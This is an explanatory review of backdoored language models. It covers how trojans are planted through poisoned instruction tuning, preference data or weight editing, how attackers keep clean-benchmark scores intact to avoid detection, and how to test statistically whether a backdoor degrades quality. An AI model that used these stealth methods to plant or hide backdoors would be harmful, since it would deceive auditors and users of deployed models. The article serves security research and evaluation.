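# Loss of helpfulness, reasoning and benchmark performance in backdoored language models

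## What is a backdoored language model, and what quality can it lose?

A backdoored language model has a planted behaviour, also called a trojan by security researchers, that appears when the input contains a chosen signal. On every other input, the model should behave like an unmodified one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), who assembled a benchmark of these attacks called *BackdoorLLM*, noted that earlier work had mostly concerned image and text classifiers, which can only get a label wrong. A model that writes essays and works through arithmetic can get worse in far more ways, many of them unrelated to the signal.

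### A model that knows its capitals

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar fine-tuned small open models (continued their training on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?". The questions often included a user's guess, which the models learned to ignore. Khilar then poisoned the data by starting a fraction of the examples with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and making their target answers agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. When a user suggests Quito, the resulting model still answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

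The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong guess is the payload. A clean prompt is any input without the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered, here 12.5%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered questions, and a working backdoor scores close to 100%. On 96 clean questions the main models got about 88% right, and a stealthy backdoor leaves that figure unchanged.

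The untriggered payload rate is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears anyway. Here, it is the share of plain questions on which the model gives in to the user's guess. This rate is narrower than the error rate, because a model that answers Cusco when the user suggested Quito has made a mistake but has not produced the payload.

Other triggers are less obvious than a nonsense phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models at poison rates of 1, 5 and 10%. Their triggers included the single word "pls", a sentence about the year, Gen-Z phrasing and any mention of a famous person. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe and writing negatively about someone.

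Li and colleagues put the attacker's aim formally. On a clean input the model should produce the normal response, and on a triggered input something close to the attacker's. Training then minimises a sum of two errors,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where the first term measures how far the model strays from good responses on clean examples, the second does the same for the attacker's responses on triggered ones, and λ sets the balance. The clean term only covers the clean examples in the training set. How the model fares on the rest of the world's clean prompts is an empirical matter.

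### Three routes into a model

Most of the attacks named so far go through instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers often take these pairs from public repositories or outside vendors, as Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *PoisonForge*, so an attacker may only need to slip a few into the collection. The attacker they simulated could only add examples, with no access to the weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The payload was a chosen year, animal, place or name that turned up in creative writing. With ten poisoned examples beside 1,000 ordinary ones, 11 of 12 open models showed the payload on more than 70% of targeted prompts, each in its most vulnerable configuration. Sun and colleagues call the attack trigger-free because the type of task switches it on, but if a topic can be a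 trigger, so can a task. A small loss on clean prompts is partly by design, since an attacker can add ordinary examples to limit it. Hughes and colleagues included untriggered copies of the poisoned instructions with normal responses, to tie the payload to the trigger, and a batch of everyday instructions to preserve general ability.

A second route is preference data. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse, so that it favours the better one. An attacker who can write or relabel some of these pairs can mark the payload as the better response whenever the trigger is present. The model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce, so the poisoned pairs can also make good answers less likely. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers backdoors from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and from direct preference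 optimisation, which trains a model directly on such pairs.

In model editing, the attacker computes and applies a change to a small set of a finished model's weights, without ordinary training. Li and colleagues, who use a method named BadEdit as their example, explain that data poisoning requires access to the training set, while editing requires access to the weights and the model's internal workings. To get others to use the altered model, the attacker can upload it to an open platform such as Hugging Face, where people may unknowingly build it into their products.

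### Loss on clean prompts

Clean-prompt loss is the score of the backdoored model minus the score of a comparison model, both on clean prompts:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{backdoored}} - S_{\text{comparison}}.$$

If the comparison model scores 70% on a test and the backdoored model scores 68.5%, the difference is −1.5 percentage points, which is a loss. For a few measures, lower is better, so an increase is a loss.

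A backdoored model can show a loss or a gain in quality depending on which model it is compared with, so the comparison model needs to be named every time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. This version did somewhat worse than the original model but kept more of the original's abilities than a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison.

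This difference does not include the harm that the payload does when somebody uses the trigger. A capital-city model can agree with every wrong guess when triggered and lose nothing on clean prompts, while a clumsy attack can make a model worse at geography even if the trigger never works. Sun and colleagues therefore report attack success, benchmark accuracy and spillover, which is the share of outputs on non-target tasks that contain the planted word. Spillover measures how often the payload appears without the trigger, and it can overlap with quality loss. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, each untriggered appearance is also a failure to refuse, and refusing such requests is part of the model's quality.

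### What the tests measure

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is the most common evidence of a model's quality. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The evaluator gives the model a question with four options, sometimes after a few solved examples, and counts as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model doesn't have to write any sentences, the test takes little compute and is repeatable, but a model could start writing badly with no effect on its score.

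ARC consists of school science questions, mostly for pupils aged about 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) put the questions that two simple programs both got wrong into a separate Challenge set. One program searched text for the answer, and the other counted word associations. One of these questions is which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, and the other options are mass, weight and hardness.

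HellaSwag tests everyday expectations by having the model read a short scene or part of a how-to article and pick the ending that really followed. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had a language model write the false endings and kept replacing those that a classifier could easily spot. People score above 95%. In WinoGrande (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), the model fills a blank with one of two candidates. For example, it must decide whether Robert, who woke up at 9:00, or Samuel, who woke up at 6:00, had less time to get ready for school. People get 94% of these questions right. WinoGrande's test answers are not public, so researchers use the validation questions instead (*WinoWhat*, 2025). Evaluators commonly score tests of this kind by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate texts.

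TruthfulQA differs from the other benchmarks. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its questions to invite popular misconceptions, such as a question about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. In the original main task, the model writes an answer and a person judges whether it asserts anything false. "No comment" passes, so a model that declined every question would count as perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore grade informativeness separately. Their multiple-choice version measures the share of probability that falls on the true reference answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses lettered options, one of which is correct. TruthfulQA scores from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

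The five tests also differ in size and in what pure guessing earns:

| Test | Questions commonly scored | Options | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 (test set) | 4 | 25% |
| ARC, Challenge set | 1,172 (test set) | usually 4 | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | about 10,000 (validation set) | 4 | 25% |
| Winogrande | 1,267 (validation set) | 2 | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 (all) | varies | varies |

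Math benchmarks demand more, because the model has to write out a solution and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take several steps. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection. Evaluators usually check only the final answer, which a program first has to find in the text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both a strict and a flexible extraction rule to step-by-step answers. The choice of rule can matter after fine-tuning, because a model that has only learned to format its answers differently may fail a strict rule even though its arithmetic is no worse.

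Researchers mostly measure open-ended helpfulness by having another language model grade the responses. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and the judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval's score is the share of instructions for which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. Some backdoor papers use a simpler yes-or-no grade. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses a judge model to grade whether each response to 218 varied instructions correctly follows the instruction, and calls the share that do clean accuracy. Khilar uses the same term for the share of capital cities that a model gets right.

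Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. It needs separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts, because a model gets worse if it refuses fewer harmful prompts or more harmless ones. For harmful prompts, Hughes and colleagues measured compliance instead, using a classifier that judged whether a response carried out the request and a second check that searched for refusal phrases. The two can disagree, since a rambling answer may neither refuse nor comply. Refusing more harmless prompts is called over-refusal, and the XSTest test set checks for it with questions that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

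Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in light of those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower is better. The model does not answer anything here, so perplexity bears on helpfulness only indirectly.

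### Who has a stake in the loss

An attacker wants people to adopt the backdoored model. Khilar remarks that an attack that badly damages clean accuracy is of little use, because the owner would notice. This incentive is clearest in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which studies backdoors that pass from a teacher model to a student model learning from its outputs. Such an attack works only if somebody chooses the teacher, and the paper offers scores on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA as evidence that its backdoored teachers "remain highly attractive on standard benchmarks". Because a small loss makes an attack more impressive, reports of small losses call for some caution when the people presenting the attack also pick the benchmarks.

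Auditors, by contrast, would benefit if backdoors changed ordinary benchmark scores, because an unexplained dip or jump would be an easy warning sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, describes trojans as dormant during normal testing and notes that many organisations take models from third parties without seeing the training data. Hughes and colleagues think TruthfulQA can provide a warning, because scores on it moved by up to 10 points in some of their models while average accuracy over four tests moved by no more than roughly 2.5 points. But they measured those shifts against a clean control, a copy trained in the same way without the poison. Their own scenario assumes an auditor with no trusted reference model, who would find it hard to know that a score had moved.

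A backdoor affects users who never type the trigger only through lower quality on clean prompts, at least until somebody tries to remove it. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem. When Hughes and colleagues pruned half of the attention heads (components that relate each token to the others) from their models, the success rate of backdoors that target refusal fell from about 21% to about 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score.

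## How small a loss can the usual tests detect?

Suppose that a model gets 60% on a maths test. Fine-tuning it on clean examples raises the score to 64%, while fine-tuning it on the same examples with some poison mixed in raises it to 62%. Next to the original, the backdoored model has gained two points, but next to the clean fine-tuned copy it has lost two. These numbers are invented, but any such experiment splits up in the same way:

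$$\underbrace{S_{\text{backdoored}} - S_{\text{original}}}_{+2} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{backdoored}} - S_{\text{control}})}_{-2} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{original}})}_{+4}$$

The −2 is the effect of the poison and the +4 is the effect of fine-tuning in general. Only a matched clean control, like the clean fine-tuned copy here, can separate them. But fine-tuning on narrow data can damage a model instead of improving it, which is how the poisoned Llama model described above could do worse than the original and still beat its clean control.

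If the researcher builds the control by deleting the poisoned examples, it gets less training than the backdoored model. If the researcher instead keeps the instructions and pairs them with normal responses, both models get the same amount of training, but the control learns something useful from the examples that taught the backdoored model its payload. Either method can be reasonable, as long as the researcher reports which one they used.

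Comparing a modified model with the original is enough to decide whether to swap one for the other, but finding out whether poisoning causes damage requires a clean control. *Instructions as Backdoors*, an early paper on poisoned instruction tuning (2023), already defined stealth as performing like an unpoisoned model on clean tests. Studies still use different baselines. Sun and colleagues compared their models with the untouched originals, while Hughes and colleagues used clean controls.

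### The standard error of a difference

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an infinite imaginary pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. If two models with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ answer separate sets of $n_A$ and $n_B$ questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

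$$SE_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference.

Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and this allows a more precise calculation. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so some of the luck of the draw cancels out. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference at all. It comes entirely from flips, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly. If *b* questions go from right to wrong in the backdoored model and *c* go from wrong to right, the difference is $(c-b)/n$ and its standard error is

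$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}},$$

where *f* is the share of questions that flip. The approximation works when the scores are close.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this approach to look for damage from compression, which poses the same statistical problem as damage from a backdoor. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that ran its attention calculations at lower numerical precision lost 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. About 9% of the answers flipped, which gives a standard error of 0.19 points, so the loss was more than four standard errors. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to about 0.44 points and make the same loss a borderline result, at about 1.8 standard errors.

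### The smallest detectable loss

A true loss of 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the measured loss too small as often as too large. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detection, which requires a true loss of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a study can still detect a smaller loss, though the chance is below 80%.

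The table applies this rule to five common tests. The entries for the first four are in percentage points and apply to two models that each score about 70%. The MT-Bench entries are in marks out of 10.

| Test | Questions | Separate question sets | Same questions, 10% flips | Same questions, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
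| MATH-500 | 500 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | 0.9 marks | 0.5 marks | 0.6 marks |

Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical flip rate between a compressed model and its original. The 20% column is closer to what one would expect for two models picked at random from a leaderboard. Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At 70% accuracy, that corresponds to a flip rate of 21%. A lightly poisoned model's flip rate is probably closer to that of a compressed model, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

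MT-Bench has no right or wrong answers, so its row in the table depends on an assumed standard deviation of 2 marks for each model's scores, and of 1.5 or 2 marks for the differences between the models on the same conversation. With 80 paired scores, a test can detect an average difference of about 0.31 times the standard deviation of the differences. (*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, gives 0.28 for 100 paired scores.) The two replies in each conversation are related, so the 160 replies are not independent observations.

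The full MMLU test can therefore detect a one-point loss, but GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500 would usually miss it. A subset of 1,000 MMLU questions would usually miss it too, because at a 10% flip rate the smallest loss it can detect is about 2.8 points.

When the model writes out its answers, researchers can detect smaller differences on a small test by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In an example from Miller with hypothetical but plausible values, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging should help on MATH-500, where Wang found that the noise from sampling answers was typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions. It can't help on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options, because those tests don't sample answers.

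### 87 right before, 84 after

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026) shows how little a small test can establish. The researchers put a backdoor into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by training 0.019% of them. The backdoored model complied with 64% of the harmful requests in one test set when given the trigger, a nonsense string, and with none otherwise. To check ordinary performance, the researchers gave the original and backdoored models 100 factual questions from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. The original got 87 right and the backdoored model got 84.

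Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.050,$$

or about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly a 13-point loss to a 7-point gain.

Fogel and colleagues attribute the gap to normal sampling noise, and they may well be right. If there were no true loss, a test of this size would still measure a loss of 3 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it would also measure a loss of 3 points or less about one time in six if the true loss were 8 points. Attributing the gap to noise assumes that the true loss is zero, which is what the check was meant to establish. If the true loss were 3 points, the test would detect it only about 9% of the time.

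A paired analysis could narrow the range, but the published table gives only totals. If six answers got worse and three got better, for example, the standard error would be 3 points and the interval would run from a 9-point loss to a 3-point gain. But no split could make the drop from 87 to 84 statistically significant. The test that Kübler and colleagues recommend treats each changed answer as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least that many losses. The strongest evidence of a loss would be three answers worse and none better, which a fair coin would produce one time in eight. Getting below the usual 5% threshold takes at least five losses with no gains, so the check could not have detected any loss smaller than 5 points.

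Two more scores give a sense of the noise. Adding the nonsense string to the questions raised the score of the original model, which has no backdoor, from 87 to 90, and that of the backdoored model from 84 to 89. A meaningless string therefore changed the original model's score by 3 points, as much as the supposed loss.

The real uncertainty may be larger still, because SQuAD has several questions about each passage. Miller lists it among the tests with clustered questions. A model that misreads a passage can miss every question about it, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages. On DROP, another reading test, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The effect here depends on how many of the 100 questions shared a passage.

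A hundred questions are too few to distinguish a harmless change from a serious one, so these results don't establish that the backdoor did damage. Three points is still the best single estimate of the loss, and the claim that ordinary usefulness is "largely preserved" may be true.

### Showing that a loss is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference, and a small test rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin *m*, so the researcher has to collect enough evidence to show that it is smaller. In the usual version, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*. If only a loss matters, it is enough for the lower end to lie above −*m*.

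For the 100 SQuAD questions, the 90% interval runs from about an 11-point loss to a 5-point gain. The data therefore support little more than the claim that the backdoor lowers the score by less than 12 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions it takes to have an 80% chance of passing such a test:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2.$$

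At the flip rates typical of compressed models, showing that two models are within 2 points of each other takes 2,164 MMLU questions or 1,184 GSM8K questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a margin of 1 point on MMLU takes 8,656. At the 14% flip rate that Singh found for competition maths, all 500 questions in MATH-500 could only show that two models are within about 4 points of each other. These figures are minimums, because they assume that the true difference is zero. If the backdoor really lowers the score by 1 point, showing that the loss is less than 2 points takes about four times as many questions.

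Claims of "no meaningful loss" seldom come with such a test. Singh examined 16 claims that compressed models were as good as their originals and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. The timing matters because someone who has seen the results can choose a margin that gives the verdict they want. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of model designs, found five of ten pairs equivalent within a margin of 0.02 on the training loss, and all ten within 0.03.

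A difference can also be both statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found that four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, yet all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. On a test as large as MMLU, a backdoor could cause a statistically significant loss that is too small to matter.

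### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far address whether one backdoored model is worse than one control, not whether poisoning tends to make models worse. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed produces a different model.

Fogel and colleagues give an example from a much smaller model, which they built to study how the attack works. They ran one version of the attack with three seeds, starting each time from a clean model that scored 100% on a simple classification task. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 99.30%, 96.85% and 99.35%, so a single run could have shown a loss of 0.7 points or 3.2. Seeds don't always matter this much. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed, and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but fewer on HellaSwag.

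Adding questions doesn't reduce this noise. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation *s*, and the researcher trains *R* backdoored models and *R* controls, the standard error becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{SE_{\text{questions}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{R}}.$$

If *s* is 1 point, an experiment with one backdoored model and one control loses most of the precision that MMLU's 14,000 questions provide. The smallest detectable effect of poisoning rises from 0.7 to about 4 points. With five models of each kind, it is about 2 points.

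Good experiments also compare more than two models on more than one benchmark, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to three or more models, which would suit comparing an original, a clean control and a backdoored model. For several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling all the questions to detect a general decline, and separately testing the largest single drop, with a correction for choosing it because it was the largest.

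### Noise from the grader

Even a simple scoring program can greatly affect a score. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one unmodified model's GSM8K output, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Using the same rule for both models in a comparison helps, but less if fine-tuning has changed one model's answer format.

A language model that grades helpfulness also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If the share of good replies falls by 5 points, the measured share falls by only (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4 points. Random mistakes make a loss look smaller and harder to detect, while consistent biases can shift the result in either direction. If the grader scores long replies higher and the poisoned examples happened to be short, the backdoored model may lose marks only because its replies are shorter. Comparing it with a matched clean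 control trained on longer examples would then make the gap look like an effect of the payload.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. As a safeguard, the paper's own procedure compares two batches of answers from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, so a test that keeps finding a difference is picking up noise.

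## How far do scores fall after poisoned instruction tuning?

The attacker in the capital-city example wants to change what the model does after "Quartz ledger:" and nothing else. Fine-tuning can't do that directly, because the same weights produce the triggered answers and the clean ones. Each training step lowers the error on one batch of examples by nudging all the trainable weights a little, and this affects other prompts too. For a small step of plain gradient descent on a training example *z*, the error on another prompt *x* changes by about

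$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla \ell(z),$$

where η is the size of the step and each gradient ∇ℓ lists how the error on that prompt responds to each weight. If both prompts benefit from the same changes, *x* improves along with *z*. If they need opposite changes, *x* gets worse, and if they have little to do with each other, *x* hardly moves. Suppose that the poisoned examples teach a model to put the year 1997 into poems. A step that makes "1997" likelier in a poem about rain may also make it slightly likelier in an answer about when a treaty was signed, but it should do next to nothing to long division.

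Adding copies of the poisoned instructions without the trigger and with normal answers can cancel some of these side effects, but mainly on prompts that resemble the added ones.

A model can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the poison. Fine-tuning optimizes the model only for its training examples, so abilities that those examples don't exercise can decay, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, tried to repair models by retraining them on refusals, and warned that more passes over the data might repair the models better but also reduce their general ability more.

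The quality of the ordinary examples also matters, because the model learns to imitate them. The everyday instructions in ToxScreen come from Alpaca, a 2023 collection older than all six models that Hughes and colleagues trained on it. If a model already writes better responses than those in the collection, imitating them makes it worse, with or without a backdoor.

### Ten poisoned examples beside a thousand

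For PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 50 examples from each of 20 ordinary language tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples. The poisoned responses made up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens in a representative run, because they were longer than average. Training ran for up to six passes over the set.

Sun and colleagues then compared each model with its original on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Across the 36 comparisons, scores rose by about 0.1 point on average. The average change, whether up or down, was 1.0 point, and the largest was a 3.4-point rise by Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge. The table breaks the changes down by test, in percentage points.

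| Test | Average change | Average size of change | Models that fell | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 | 0.6 | 9 of 12 | −1.4 (Mistral-7B) | +0.5 (Qwen-2-7B) |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 1.0 | 7 of 12 | −2.4 (Gemma-2-9B) | +1.9 (Qwen-3-8B) |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.9 | 1.5 | 3 of 12 | −2.0 (Qwen-3-4B) | +3.4 (Qwen-2-14B) |

Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation. That is plausible for most of the ARC-Challenge scores, since the test has only 1,172 questions, but not for the larger changes on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000. Gemma-2-9B fell from 80.0% to 77.6%, a drop of about four standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent, and more than seven if 10% of answers switched between right and wrong. The choice of questions also cannot explain Qwen-3-8B's rise of 1.9 points. Fine-tuning improved some of these models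 and made others worse, which the average does not show.

MMLU scores fall less, but more consistently. If the 12 models are treated as a random sample, the average loss is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. An interval that excludes zero on only one of three tests is weak evidence, and hardly anyone choosing a model would care about 0.4 points.

The paper's summaries slightly understate the losses. Sun and colleagues write that the poisoned models stay within 1 point of the originals, and in their conclusion that the benchmarks drop by at most 1 point. But 1 point is the average size of the change, and seven of the 36 scores fell by more than that.

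The bigger problem is that Sun and colleagues' benchmark tables don't include a model trained only on the clean data, even though their formal definition of the attack requires the poisoned model's ordinary answers to be about as good as that model's. The results therefore show that scores on these three tests change little when the poisoned model replaces the original, but they don't separate the effect of the poison from that of the clean training data.

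Sun and colleagues also ran the benchmarks on only one version of the attack, in which each poisoned response mentions the same year five times. This version is one of their strongest, so it was a sensible choice if they could test only one, but versions that use names, animals or places might have had different side effects.

The planted words rarely appeared in responses to tasks outside the training set. Sun and colleagues searched 500 outputs from 50 such tasks. On average, 0.47% of the outputs contained the planted word, up from zero before fine-tuning, and the worst single configuration reached 6.6%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had the highest averages, at about 1.4% and 1.3%. The search only looks for the planted word, so it doesn't detect rambling or incorrect answers that lack it.

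### Comparing against clean controls

Hughes and colleagues trained clean controls for ToxScreen by leaving the poisoned examples out of each training set. The base models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, and most of the backdoored models were trained at a poison rate of 10%, about ten times that of PoisonForge.

The backdoored models' averages over four tests stayed within roughly 2.5 points of their controls' averages, but some differences on TruthfulQA were much larger. In a forum post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the differences ran from about −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA and were mostly around zero on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. A 10-point change on one test moves a four-test average by only 2.5 points if the other three scores stay the same.

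TruthfulQA scores fell when the backdoor's payload switched off refusals, and rose when it made the model negative about everything or about one famous person. The choice of questions can't explain a 10-point change. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so even if a fifth of the answers flipped between right and wrong, a change that large would be more than six standard errors.

Variation between training runs might explain part of the change in TruthfulQA scores, if any fine-tuning makes scores on that test fluctuate. Comparing two clean controls trained with different seeds would show how much they fluctuate. But random variation should not lower scores for one kind of payload and raise them for the others, so the payload probably has some effect.

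Hughes and colleagues don't offer a mechanism. One guess is that the questions favour a contrary attitude, because a model trained to be negative may be quicker to reject popular misconceptions. If so, the higher score is a side effect of the payload leaking into clean answers rather than an improvement in honesty. The controls for the refusal backdoors were trained to refuse harmful requests, with no examples of compliance. This may have made them more cautious, which would make the backdoored models look worse by comparison. Both ideas would be easy to test by reading the answers that flipped.

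In their paper, Hughes and colleagues describe the degradation on clean tasks as negligible, but in their forum post they write that naive backdoor techniques "often fry the models in ways that would make them undeployable".

The paper's description of the changes as "negligible" is more accurate for the benchmarks. Nobody would reject a model for scoring a point or two below a control on HellaSwag. The TruthfulQA changes are not negligible, though about half of them are increases.

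The post's claim makes more sense for safety than for capability. Its main example is that the backdoored models became easier to jailbreak, since strings other than the trigger also got them to comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the median random token produced compliance on 53% of the test prompts, and two of the six base models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful prompts with no trigger. A developer who ran a basic safety test would probably not release these models. But the steering backdoors almost never showed their payload on clean prompts, and the post reports that most models did not leak the refusal payload. "Often" is therefore too strong for the whole collection, though it is fair for refusal backdoors in some of the larger models.

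### Does the model still write well?

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used MT-Bench to check the quality of their backdoored models' replies. Their backdoor makes a model comply with a harmful request when its own previous reply contains a trigger word such as "dormant". They backdoored four chat models with each of three trigger words at poison rates of 5, 10 and 20%, making 36 models in total. The table gives the change in MT-Bench score, in marks, averaged over the three trigger words.

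| Model | Baseline score | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.20 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.96 | +0.02 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 4.51 | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.76 | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Average | | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.31 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 30 of the 36 backdoored models scored below their clean baselines, and the average drop across all 36 was 0.24 marks. The largest drop was 0.75 marks, about a sixth, in a version of Gemma with a baseline score of 4.51. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see "almost no difference from clean baselines".

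Most of these losses are individually too small to detect with MT-Bench's 80 conversations. Only four exceed 0.5 marks, all of them in Gemma. The count of 30 losses out of 36 overstates the evidence, because the nine versions of each model share one baseline score. If that baseline were 0.2 marks too high by chance, all nine would seem to have lost 0.2 marks. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether the baselines are the original models or clean fine-tuned copies. If they are the originals, fine-tuning for 14 passes over 1,000 conversations could have caused the whole loss, even without the poison.

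Comparing the models trained with 5% poison to those trained with 20% in the same data avoids both problems. The two groups had the same number of training conversations and passes, so most of the general effect of fine-tuning should cancel out, and the comparison doesn't use the baseline. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the model with 20% poison scored lower, by 0.20 marks on average. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The pairs aren't fully independent, since they share four base models and one set of questions, but this is fairly good evidence that the mixture with more poison made clean answers worse.

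It is less clear that the poison itself caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 conversations and paired every poisoned one with a matching refusal. Going from 5% to 20% poison therefore also raised refusals from 50 to 200 and cut ordinary conversations from 900 to 600. The model may have got worse because it saw fewer good answers. If the poisoned replies and refusals were shorter than the ordinary ones, it may also have learned to write shorter replies, which judge models tend to score lower.

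As further evidence that the models stayed useful, Zhang and colleagues report that the models gave what the paper calls normal answers at least 97% of the time when a user asked a harmless question after the trigger had appeared in the conversation. But the judge in this test was told to look only for harmful content and to ignore quality, relevance and correctness, so a harmless answer counted as normal even if it was irrelevant or wrong.

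### Earlier chat models

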